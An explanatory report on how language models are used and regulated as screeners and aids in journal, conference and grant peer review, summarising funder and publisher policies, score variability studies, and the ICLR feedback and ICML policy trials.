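# Language models as screeners of manuscripts, peer reviews and grant applications

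## How submissions are screened and where language models enter

In peer review, journals, conferences and research funders ask independent experts to judge work before they publish or fund it. Editors reject many papers before any outside expert sees them, and grant panels discuss only some of the applications they receive. Large language models, which are trained on text and can read a document and then write about it or score it, are now used at most of these stages. Sometimes the organisers introduce them, but often reviewers use them privately. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing.

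A screener is any person or system whose output affects whether a submission goes on to the next stage. This can be a language model or an editor who reads the submission only briefly.

### The path of a journal paper

A paper submitted to a journal first goes through a clerical check. According to PLOS's *Publication process*, a technical editor at the open-access publisher looks for blurry figures, missing ethics statements and incomplete author affiliations. The checks described in BioMed Central's *Editorial process after submission* also cover competing interests and plagiarism. If a paper fails, its authors can usually fix the problem by supplying what was missing.

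Next an editor reads the paper and decides whether to send it to outside experts. Skipper, editor in chief of *Nature*, wrote in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* (2021) that the journal's staff editors, who have research experience, weigh how new the work is and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A paper that fails is rejected without expert review, which is called a desk rejection. Journals vary in how much explanation they give. Papers that pass go to two or three reviewers, who advise the editor, often over several rounds. The editor then makes the decision. PLOS ONE's *Editorial and Peer Review Process* page, for instance, lists the options as accept, minor revision, major revision and reject. The author receives the decision in a letter, normally with the reviewers' reports.

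Journals rarely publish how many manuscripts they reject at each stage, but Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026) released data on submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances* from 2015 to 2020 in *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*. *Science* received 68,047 manuscripts. Its editors rejected 28.1% on their own and sent 69.5% to a board of outside experts, who give quick advice and a score from 1 to 10 that authors do not see. After receiving the board's advice, the editors declined three quarters of those manuscripts. *Five years of submissions to Science and Science Advances*, by Science and Humanity Lab, counts only 11,845 manuscripts that reached formal peer review, so 83% of submissions never got one. *Science* accepted 4,181 manuscripts, about 6% of the total.

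### The path of a conference paper

In computer science, conferences review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. They have fixed deadlines, so tens of thousands of papers can arrive in the same week. The first check is again a formal one. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) reports that nearly 29,000 papers entered the main track of its 2026 conference and roughly 23,000 remained after it removed those that broke its policies. Typical violations are naming the authors in the paper and exceeding the length limit.

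The decision then passes through several levels. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Reviewers read their assigned papers and recommend a decision. An area chair guides the discussion among them and writes a meta-review, which summarizes the reviews and makes a recommendation. Senior area chairs look over borderline cases and help the program chairs make the final decisions. In 2026 ICML had 17,886 reviewers and four program chairs. Many of the reviewers were authors whom the conference required to review in return for submitting.

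Some conferences also reject papers partway through review. Under the rules that AAAI (2026) published for its 2027 meeting, every paper gets three reviewers, and a paper with sufficiently negative reviews is rejected immediately, before its authors can respond. The remaining papers receive up to five reviews. Their authors then have one week to correct mistakes before the committee's discussion and the final decision.

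### The path of a grant application

Unlike journals, which judge results, funders judge plans and have a budget to divide. *The Peer Review Process*, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, describes two levels of review. The first assesses scientific merit, and the second assesses relevance to the mission of the institute that would fund the work. According to *Peer Review Process*, a guide from NIH's mental health institute (NIMH), panels made up mostly of scientists from outside the federal government handle the first level. Three assigned reviewers write critiques of each application. The panel then discusses the more promising applications and gives each an overall impact score. An advisory council with scientific and public members does the second review, and the institute's director makes the funding decision.

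Review panels already sift submissions, removing or ranking some before the fuller review, and this sift has become stricter. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) cuts the share of applications that most panels discuss from the usual 50% or so to 30–35%. Panels label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", and these applications can still be funded. They label the lowest third "not competitive and not discussed". Every applicant still receives the three written critiques. Applicants whose proposals were discussed also receive their score and a few bullet points, which replace the old narrative of the discussion.

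### More submissions than reviewers

NIH changed its rules because of volume. It had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 council round, before the small business applications came in. The previous record was 33,640, for the May 2026 round. NIH first had to adopt the shortened format because a lapse in government funding in late 2025 left it with a backlog of missed meetings, so it will take data from more rounds to tell how much of the pressure lasts.

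Growth is steeper at the AI conferences. AAAI's initial submissions rose from about 15,000 for 2025 to more than 30,000 for 2026, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). The larger figure counts abstracts, as the program chairs Jenkins and Taylor (2026) explain in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, and fewer full papers followed. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) grew from 11,603 to 19,525 in one year. The researcher Hiemstra (2026) wrote in an October social media post that the next edition had received 60,000, more than all its earlier years combined, but that figure does not come from the organisers.

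The number of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. ICLR (2026) had 68% more papers than the year before but only 18% more reviewers. Requiring authors to review closes only part of the gap, because about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. AAAI nearly tripled its committee to over 28,000 people, which meant recruiting less experienced reviewers.

Submissions have grown less sharply in other fields. In economics, *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports uneven growth in working papers and a less dramatic rise in submissions, even though between a quarter and a half of all working papers showed signs of AI writing. Submission volume is therefore a much stronger reason for machine screening at a machine learning conference than at a typical economics journal.

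### Five roles for a model

A model can enter these paths in five roles.

- A checker tests a submission against one requirement at a time: is there an ethics statement, is the paper within the page limit, do the cited works exist? A person can usually confirm the answer quickly.
- A sifter scores or ranks whole submissions before the experts see them, so that the weakest leave early or wait at the back of the queue.
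- An assistant works for a human reviewer, who might ask it to explain a proof or tidy the wording of a review. ICML allowed some of its 2026 reviewers limited help of this kind and forbade it to others.
- An author of reviews writes the whole thing, and the result is a machine review. AISTATS's *Call for Papers*, for a 2027 conference on AI and statistics, schedules an "AI review" for release to authors together with the human ones; AAAI had piloted the idea for its 2026 conference.
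- A detector estimates whether a model wrote a text. Editors can point it at manuscripts or at the reviews themselves, and its output concerns where the words came from, not whether the work is any good.

In practice, these roles overlap. A checker becomes a sifter once a failed check means automatic rejection, and an assistant that suggests a paper's weaknesses has written a good part of the review. How much a tool's output affects the decision matters more than its label. By that measure, Google's Paper Assistant Tool is not a screener, because Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues offered its comments to authors before reviewing began and withheld them from all reviewers and chairs (*Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, 2026).

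### Where a score comes from

There are two common ways to get a number out of a model.

One way to screen submissions with a language model is to prompt a general model. The operator pastes in the manuscript, the venue's criteria and a request for ratings, and the model answers in text. Verma's study did this with 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Six OpenAI models received the conference's reviewer guidelines and rated each paper from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including originality, impact and an overall recommendation. An editor can change what such a screener looks for by rewriting the prompt in minutes, but the ratings also reflect tendencies the model acquired in training.

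The other way is to train a classifier on past decisions. The developer collects old submissions and their outcomes, then adjusts the system until it predicts acceptance from the text, typically as a probability. Nobody has to spell out the criteria, but the classifier learns whatever went with acceptance in the past, whether or not it was a good reason to accept. This can go unnoticed when two classifiers rank papers similarly. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) tested two released acceptance predictors on ICLR papers with rewritten paragraphs and found that similar rankings do not show whether the predictors react alike to an edit.

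A prompted model can give the same paper different scores, even within a minute. It writes its answer one piece of text at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece and then drawing one more or less at random according to those probabilities. If it gives "6" a 55% chance of being the rating and "5" a 35% chance, both scores will probably appear in ten runs. If the model writes its comments before the rating, random variation in the comments also affects the score. For example, a stray phrase about limited novelty makes a low rating more likely. A setting called temperature controls how freely the model departs from its most likely choice.

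How much scores vary between runs depends on the model. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had each of six models review ten papers ten times. For four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about half a rating point. For Gemini 3.5 Flash it was 1.24 points, enough to put a borderline paper above the threshold in one run and below it in the next.

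Averaging a model's scores over several runs removes some of the noise, but it doesn't correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared scores of 6 or more with the real decisions on 230 papers. Agreement beyond chance was about 0.05, where 1 would be perfect, regardless of how many runs were averaged.

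The overall level of scores varies much more between models than between repeated runs of the same model. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave the same 150 papers to six model reviewers. Four rated between 80 and 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two rated only 7 to 17% that high. For comparison, ICLR accepted 27.4% of its 2026 submissions. A new version of a model can also shift its scores, so *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) warns against reading model scores as stable measurements of quality. A rule such as "reject everything below 5" means little until someone has tested it on the exact model and prompt in use.

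### False rejections and false passes

Any screener makes two kinds of mistake. A false rejection is a submission it removes that would have been accepted or funded after full review, and a false pass is one it lets through that would have been turned down. Both definitions use the full-review decision as the standard, even though that decision can be wrong.

A false rejection at screening is harder to correct than a false pass, which wastes reviewers' time but can still be caught at a later stage. The rejected submission goes no further, and the venue has no record of the error. Zhang and colleagues had five years of data from *Science* and still could not tell how reviewers would have judged the papers that editors turned away.

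One of the few measurements of desk rejection comes from an abstract at the Peer Review Congress, a meeting for research on peer review. At the journal *Obstetrics & Gynecology*, editorial board members could veto a proposed desk rejection, and they did so for 43 of 5,664 submitted manuscripts. After peer review, the journal rejected 39 of the 43 and accepted the other four with revisions. Over the same period it desk-rejected 1,116 papers, which avoided 2,825 review requests. These figures suggest the editors' judgement was decent, but the sample is small, it includes only papers in which a colleague had seen promise, and nobody sent the 1,116 desk-rejected papers out for review to check those decisions.

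With a scoring model, raising the cut-off rejects more good papers, and lowering it lets more weak ones through. Four of the six models in Verma's study recommended nearly every paper, at a conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter. A screen based on those scores would wrongly reject almost no papers, but it would also save almost no work. The two harsh reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* would reject too many. If a conference would accept 27% of its papers and the screen passes only 17%, more than a third of the good ones are lost, however well the model ranks them. Even a screen that wrongly removed only one in twenty of the 5,357 papers ICLR accepted in 2026 would have shut out about 270.

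### Four views on how far to go

People who run or study peer review have drawn four different conclusions about what models should do in it.

1. Keep models out of the judgement: only accountable human experts should assess the merit of research, whatever software does with the paperwork.
2. Let them assist: a reviewer may use a model for parts of the work, provided that the reviewer forms the verdict and answers for it.
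3. Let them sift first: a model may pick out the submissions least likely to succeed, so that experts can spend their time on the rest.
4. Let them write official reviews: the venue itself should commission machine reviews, label them as such and put them before authors and decision-makers.

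## The case for keeping models out of the judgement

People who want only humans to judge research object when a model assesses merit, or does so much of the reading that the verdict is no longer really the reviewer's, but they rarely object to software that does clerical checks. They argue from four premises: unpublished work is confidential, someone has to answer for a decision, models are bad at recognising what is new, and researchers owe one another a reading by a peer. These premises don't all justify the same rule. For example, a secure model would remove the reason for a ban based on confidentiality, but not for one based on what researchers owe one another.

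### Confidentiality

A grant application describes work not yet done. If it leaks, a competitor can do the work first, and applicants who fear this will leave out detail. NIH's *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality*, which explains the agency's 2023 ban, says that a model can't write a critique of an application without substantial, privileged information from it. Nobody can guarantee where the model will send or store that information, so NIH treats using one as a breach in itself.

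NIH's 23 June notice, *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), put the ban into effect. Reviewers may not use language models or other generative AI to analyse applications or formulate critiques. They certify this before each meeting, and members of NIH's advisory councils must sign a similar agreement. NIH may make an exception for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility, if the reviewer tells the official in charge beforehand. A breach of confidentiality can end a reviewer's service or, if severe, lead to criminal or civil action. NIH (2026) restated the ban in May. In October the agency began writing "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to comply with an executive order. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) changes only the term and does not mention peer review.

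The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of basic research in the US, has a narrower rule. Its *Notice to Research Community*, dated 14 December 2023, forbids reviewers from uploading proposals or review records to "non-approved" generative tools. NSF treats anything entered into a tool outside its firewall as public, and warns that the operator may train the model on it and so expose it to other users. Reviewers may still enter information that is already public. NSF had not approved any tools when the notice came out (Taylor, 2023, *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews*), so reviewers could not upload proposals to any generative tool, but the wording allows NSF to approve a secure one later.

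A university or funder can guard against leaks by running a model on its own computers, or by signing a contract that stops the provider from storing the text or training on it. Funders already trust such arrangements for their own staff. The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, issued by a group of British funders and revised in June 2026, forbids reviewers to enter applications into generative tools to develop their reviews, but allows the funders themselves to process applications with tools they have vetted for security. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* gives the example of staff checking whether an application is eligible or within a scheme's remit, though Wellcome doesn't let models assess quality. If an application is safe in a vetted tool when staff use it, the risk of a leak can't be the reason to keep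 reviewers from using the same tool.

Marginal Revolution's *Should the NIH allow AI for peer review?* (2023) relayed a complaint from a correspondent, Raghuveer Parthasarathy, that NIH had used none of the legitimate arguments against AI in grant review. He had a point, because NIH's ban covers even a model running on a laptop with no internet connection, while the stated reason applies only to tools that send data elsewhere. That reason is even weaker for a manuscript already posted as a preprint.

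In one test, though, privately hosted models agreed with human reviewers less than a commercial model did. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' scores for 50 papers submitted to ICLR with the human reviewers' average scores. GPT-5, used through OpenAI's servers, had a correlation of 0.62 with the reviewers. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, two open models run on the researchers' own machines, had correlations of −0.01 and 0.13, neither distinguishable from zero. The test covered only two open models, both from 2025, and a contract with a provider would have avoided the trade-off between confidentiality and agreement with reviewers. A funder concerned about confidentiality has good reason to control which tools reviewers use, but little reason to ban them all permanently.

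### Accountability

A rejected applicant should be able to get reasons from a person who can defend those reasons, and the funder needs to be able to correct that person or stop inviting them to review. A model can produce reasons, but nobody can discipline it for bad ones. A reviewer who left the reading to a model is also poorly placed to answer a panel member who disagrees, because the reviewer never formed the judgement in dispute.

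The European Research Council (ERC), which funds frontier research across Europe, has turned this argument into detailed rules. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), adopted in March, separates confidentiality from a principle called "non-delegation". Under that principle, reviewers may not have a model summarise a proposal to save time, even if the model runs on their own computer. They also may not use a private tool to assess the methods or novelty, or to write a first draft for later editing. The ERC forbids asking a model whether a finished review has missed anything important, because deciding what is important is part of the reviewer's job. Reviewers may use a model to polish or translate their own text and to search for background on the topic, provided they don't disclose the proposal. They may also use a secure tool to expand their own bullet points into paragraphs,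 although the ERC prefers to receive the bullet points.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder in Britain, comes close to the same position. It launched its policy in September 2024, according to Wired-Gov's *Use of generative AI in application preparation and assessment*. In the version online in July 2026, UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets assessors use generative AI only to refine their language, and only if no part of the application goes into the tool. UKRI says it chooses assessors for their expertise and values their "unique perspectives". If it upholds an allegation of misconduct, it can indefinitely bar an assessor from reviewing, a penalty that would not deter a model.

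Someone who favours assisted review can accept all of this and still reject the ban. The person who signs a review can be responsible for it whatever tools they used, much as a researcher is responsible for a statistical analysis done with software. NSF takes this approach to misconduct. Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI* records that since December 2025 NSF's definition has covered fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI tools, including by people reviewing proposals. The ERC also used to rely on signers taking responsibility. Its president, Maria Leptin, called a ban "unpoliceable" in an interview for Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation* and said that individuals should take full responsibility for what they submit.

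A signature doesn't tell an applicant what the model contributed, however. A Polish company that had failed to win a grant from the European Innovation Council complained that its evaluators had used outside AI systems. When the agency running the scheme asked the evaluators, some admitted using AI to edit their reviews and look up background information. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry in February 2026. She found insufficient grounds to pursue the company's objections to the evaluation itself and looked at the rules instead. By her decision in November, the European Commission had specified that evaluators may use such tools only for ancillary tasks and must document what they do. She called that an improvement but thought it "not optimal" that evaluators hand over the documentation only after someone complains.

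Limited assistance seems unlikely to undermine accountability when there is such a record and the reviewer has read the proposal. The premise counts much more strongly against a screener that removes applications before anyone has read them.

### Recognising novelty

Models learn from existing text, which is a poor guide to new ideas. Experienced researchers also know things that never reach print, such as which approaches several laboratories tried and dropped. Human reviewers make different mistakes from one another, so an odd proposal that fails with one panel may find a supporter on another. If many funders used the same model, the proposal could meet the same objection everywhere.

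The evidence so far concerns overall scores, which is not quite the same thing. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open models score 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils. The best model's scores, averaged over ten runs, had a mean correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. The gap was much wider for members of the funding panels, whose scores had a mean correlation of 0.14 with the model's and 0.38 with one another's. Perhaps panellists recognise something in a proposal that the model misses, but they may also agree more because they work from the same information. The correlations can't separate these explanations.

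Fichtl and colleagues found a similar shortfall in their conference papers. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones on average. The gap was 0.87 for GPT-5 and almost zero for the two open models. The comparison favours the human reviewers, because their scores helped determine which papers were accepted. The models also had no web access, so they couldn't look up earlier work, which is most of what checking novelty involves. Every model in the two studies dates from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

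Human panels don't set a high standard for models to meet. Two reviewers' scores for the same application correlate at only 0.24, so luck plays a large part. Panels also have particular trouble with unusual ideas. Stone (2026), writing as NSF's acting head in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, concedes that some high-potential proposals may be "too divisive for committee consensus". It is therefore unfair to compare a model with an ideal expert who spots every breakthrough. But NSF's remedy does little to support using models. The agency plans to experiment with "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion an exceptional proposal that the panel might not agree on. This relies on one person's conviction, which averaging a model's scores over ten runs does not replicate.

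### An exchange between peers

Researchers review other people's work partly because others review theirs. One objection to using models is that this exchange entitles an author to the attention of someone who knows the problem. A machine review doesn't provide that attention even if every comment is correct, so better models would not resolve the objection.

PREreview, a platform where researchers publish reviews of preprints, comes closest to adopting this as policy. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, wrote on 29 October that "all reviews should be authored by people". He wants readers to know whether a person or a machine wrote a review "regardless of the quality of the review". Secrecy can't be the main concern, because preprints are public, but he does object to reviewers feeding them to models that may train on them without the authors' consent. He also points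 out that authors who want an AI review can prompt one themselves. A reviewer who submits one therefore gives them very little.

PREreview lets reviewers use a model to help with ideas or structure if they declare it, but they should never feed in a whole preprint and ask for a review. A declared review is labelled "AI-supported review" and goes into the public domain. PREreview also keeps it off the reviewer's record at ORCID, the registry that credits researchers with their work. Reviewers don't need to declare occasional polishing of grammar and style, because PREreview worries that readers would hold the declaration against people who write in English as a second language.

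But much of peer review, from desk rejection at *Science* to compulsory reviewing at ICML, looks nothing like this exchange. A public funder also has duties to taxpayers, and if a model helped it choose better research, the courtesy researchers owe each other would be a weak reason not to use one. An author might also prefer a thorough machine report to two hurried paragraphs from a colleague. The premise is most convincing on a platform like PREreview, whose purpose is conversation, and least convincing at an early sift, where authors may get hardly any explanation.

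### How common bans are

Funders are stricter than many journals and conferences. Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 111 leading venues between 1 and 27 May 2026. They included 63 AI conferences from the top two grades of a standard computer science ranking and 48 medical journals, the eight with the highest impact factors in each of six clinical categories. They sorted each venue's policy, or its publisher's where the venue inherited one, into one of four groups.

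| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences (63) | Medical journals (48) |
|---|---|---|
| AI use banned | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Venue runs AI-assisted reviewing itself | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

The two venues in the bottom row are AAAI and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*.

The two communities differ more than the table suggests, because "some uses allowed" means different things in each. The conferences in that group mostly permit help with language. Of the 18 medical journals in the group, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript to AI tools. Together with the journals that ban AI outright, that makes 43 of the 48 medical journals that keep manuscripts out of reviewers' AI tools. Fichtl and colleagues attribute the difference to medicine's more developed publication ethics, particularly the shared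 recommendations from an international committee of medical editors that most of the journals subscribe to.

Bans don't seem to have become more common in medicine recently. A 2024 study of leading medical journals found that 59% of those with guidance banned AI in review, and the 2026 figure works out at 60% of those with any policy, although the two samples differ. Journals often inherit their rules from their publishers, so a few large publishers may account for many of the 28 bans. Conference rules are less settled. Kim and colleagues describe them as changing rapidly, with venues disagreeing over whether reviewers may enter a paper's text into a model and whether they must disclose using one.

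### Handling the volume without models

A ban doesn't shorten the queue, so its supporters need another way to manage it. NIH has kept its ban, and its panels now discuss a smaller share of applications. It also accepts no more than six applications a year that name the same principal investigator, partly because AI tools have made applications much easier to produce.

UKRI is trying a wider range of measures from October 2026. It plans to work with research organisations to limit the number of applications to popular schemes, and to test a sift by its own staff, who could desk-reject applications. It will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. These measures keep the judgement with people, but a cap on applications can exclude a good idea before anyone has read it, and a staff member sifting outside their own field can wrongly reject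 an application, just as a model can.

Even UKRI isn't ruling models out for good. The same package includes a retrospective trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with UKRI's decisions. The trial should show how often a model would have rejected applications that UKRI funded, but not whether it was wrong to recommend a proposal that the panel turned down, because nobody funded that work.

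## The case for letting models assist human reviewers

A reviewer who knows a field well may still be confused by an unfamiliar definition or struggle to put a fair criticism into good English. A model can help with both without having to judge the paper's quality. People who favour assisted review want to allow this kind of help.

Part of the case is practical. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain why ICML's chairs gave up the previous year's total ban. The chairs had surveyed past reviewers, and about 40% of respondents said that losing a model's help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. Only 224 people answered the two surveys, so the figure is rough. Day, Xhabija and Gopalan (2026), in *LLM tool use in manuscript review*, add that trying to eliminate models would lead to more hidden use. They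 would rather have reviewers disclose how they used a model and attach its output to the report, and have editors tell authors about it.

Supporters of assistance disagree about which tasks belong to the reviewer. ICML's chairs divide the work by stage. They allow a model to help a reviewer understand the paper and, later, word the review, but not to help with the critique in between. Day and colleagues divide it by type of question. They would let a model check a paper's consistency, statistical power and choice of methods, and would leave novelty and significance to people. ICML would count much of that checking as critique.

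### Where policies draw the line

ICML's permissive rule for 2026 let reviewers put a submission into a "privacy-compliant" model, one whose operator doesn't train on logged data and limits how long it keeps that data. Reviewers could ask the model to clarify a passage, explain background concepts, find related work or polish the finished review. They could not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or even a summary. In ICML's sample workflow, the reviewer writes down a judgement and the main reasons for it without the model, then returns to it only for help with the wording.

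Elsevier, one of the largest journal publishers, is stricter about the manuscript. Its *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, forbids reviewers to enter any part of a submission into an AI tool, even a private one. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026), which the company published in August, says reviewers may use a private tool to improve the language or structure of their own report, provided that the text they enter contains no confidential content from the manuscript.

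That condition is hard to meet, because a useful review is full of such content. A comment like "the effect disappears without the two largest hospitals" reveals an unpublished result. Elsevier's earlier policy seems to have been stricter. Another journal's *Generative AI Policies* page, apparently copied from an older Elsevier text, tells reviewers not to upload their report at all, even to make it more readable. The problem may shrink if Elsevier offers its own tool. Its head of generative AI policy told Panda that the company is working on AI support for reviewers inside its editorial systems.

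The American Astronomical Society (AAS), which publishes the *Astrophysical Journal*, puts more weight on reading. AAS Journals' *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing* (September 2026 version) require a referee to read the whole paper carefully and be able to justify a recommendation. AAS prohibits the use of any model that might train on uploads. It accepts suggestions directly from a model if the referee labels them in the report, whereas ICML doesn't let reviewers ask a model for suggestions. AAS also warns that a model may have been trained on an earlier version of the paper from the internet, so its comments may not fit the version under review.

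| Use of a model | ICML, permissive rule | Elsevier | AAS Journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the manuscript | Yes, in a privacy-compliant tool | No | Only in a tool that won't train on it |
| Polishing the report | Yes | Yes, in a private tool and without manuscript content | Yes |
| Summarising the paper | No | No, since it requires the manuscript | Not in place of reading it |
| Checking for errors | Not addressed | No, since it requires the manuscript | Yes for source code |
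| Declaring the use | Not required | Required, except for basic spelling and grammar checks | Required |

### When a question becomes a judgement

Suppose a reviewer can't see why one line of a proof follows from the line before and asks a model. ICML's permissive rule treats this as a clarifying question, but it forbids asking a model for weaknesses. If the model replies that the step fails when a certain quantity is negative, the reviewer has a weakness to report. Rewording the question doesn't avoid this, because a model can give the same answer to "why does this hold?" and "does this hold?"

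Kim and colleagues note that ACL Rolling Review, which manages reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, explicitly permits tools that help check proofs. ICML did not specify whether reviewers could use such tools. Kim and colleagues later surveyed ICML's reviewers, and 40.7% of those under the permissive rule said they had used a model to check technical correctness.

A good argument for letting models assist reviewers is that a reviewer can check a specific objection. If a model objects that a step in a proof fails when a quantity is negative, the reviewer can work through that case and then defend the point to the authors without mentioning the model. The reviewer can't test a model's opinion that the paper is "incremental" in the same way. This supports the division that Day and colleagues propose. The risk is that a reviewer will check only the steps the model flags and leave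 the rest of the proof to the model, which the finished review won't reveal.

Searching for related work creates a similar difficulty. ICML lets reviewers ask a model to identify overlaps with earlier papers, yet a list of overlaps is a large part of an assessment of novelty. Turning notes into prose is another borderline case. The ERC accepts it in a secure tool, while ICML's rule permits polishing, forbids drafting and doesn't cover anything in between. Among reviewers under the permissive rule, 22.8% reported turning notes into prose with a model. If a reviewer's note reads "baselines weak" and the model expands it to four sentences, the model has to add criticism that the reviewer didn't write.

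### A model that advised reviewers

The ERC does not let reviewers ask a language model what they have missed, but ICLR had a model comment on reviews for its 2025 conference soon after reviewers submitted them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the system and tested it in a randomised trial, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025).

The feedback system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks in reviews. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the paper and the review, without the reviewer's scores, and each drafted comments. Further calls to the same model merged the two lists, removed inaccurate or nitpicking comments and formatted the rest. Automated tests then blocked feedback that, for example, only restated what the reviewer had written. The process took about a minute and cost about 50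 cents per review. Each reviewer could ignore the comments, which only that reviewer and the program chairs could see.

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be eligible for feedback. This made 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews eligible. The system rated 2,692 of these as good enough already and failed its own tests on another 829, so the remaining 18,946 received comments.

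Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments and 9.4% of those in the control group. The gap probably overstates the system's effect a little, because the first figure excludes reviews that needed no advice, which reviewers had less reason to revise. But a difference of 17 percentage points is far too large for that exclusion alone to explain.

Being selected for feedback lengthened the average review by only 14 words. The increase of about 80 words that Thakkar and colleagues give in their abstract is for reviewers who chose to revise after feedback. These reviewers also tended to have submitted early, which suggests that they were already more conscientious.

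To measure quality, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revision 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues had drawn the sample from revised reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The result therefore shows that following the advice usually produced a review that these readers preferred, but it doesn't measure how much the feedback improved reviews in general, since about three quarters of the reviews that received it didn't change. Length could also explain some of the preference. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded without adding useful information.

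One of the published examples shows how easily help with wording can turn into help with content. A reviewer complained that a paper dealt only with image classification, and the system offered two sample questions about extending the method to other visual tasks, although Thakkar and colleagues had not designed it to suggest new ideas. The reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. ICML's permissive rule would have forbidden the reviewer to ask a model for the questions.

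Authors wrote rebuttals that were 48 words longer, on average, to reviews selected for LLM feedback than to other reviews. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025) counts the longer exchanges as better engagement, though a longer rebuttal also takes the author more work. Changes in average scores did not differ between the two groups. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. With roughly 7,700 papers in one group and 3,900 in the other, the trial makes a large effect on acceptance unlikely, but the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about three percentage points.

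In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the comments. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper. Their resistance should reassure anyone who expects reviewers to defer to a model, but it also means that some may have dismissed a correct objection.

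### Two rules at one conference

ICLR kept the same rules for all its reviewers and varied only whether they received advice. In 2026, ICML varied the rules themselves. Its conservative rule banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive rule allowed the limited help described above. As Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, authors could insist on the ban for their paper, but any of them who served as reviewers then had to be willing to follow it too.

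Authors were more relaxed than the chairs' surveys had suggested. About half of the survey respondents had said they would require the ban, but authors required it for only 29.4% of the 23,918 papers in the main track. Of the reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% preferred the ban and 33.9% preferred the permissive rule. The other half would accept either.

These preferences allowed Kim and colleagues to run two experiments with the organisers. In the first, the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the permissive rule and switched a random tenth of them to the ban, so every reviewer of those papers had to work without a model. The remaining papers could have both reviewers who were allowed to use a model and reviewers who were not.

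| Average outcome | Switched to the ban (1,686 papers) | Permissive rule (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The permissive rule made no detectable difference to acceptance or average scores. The smaller group had 1,686 papers, so the experiment could have missed a change of about two percentage points in the acceptance rate, but it is unlikely to have missed a much larger one. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference in ratings halved.

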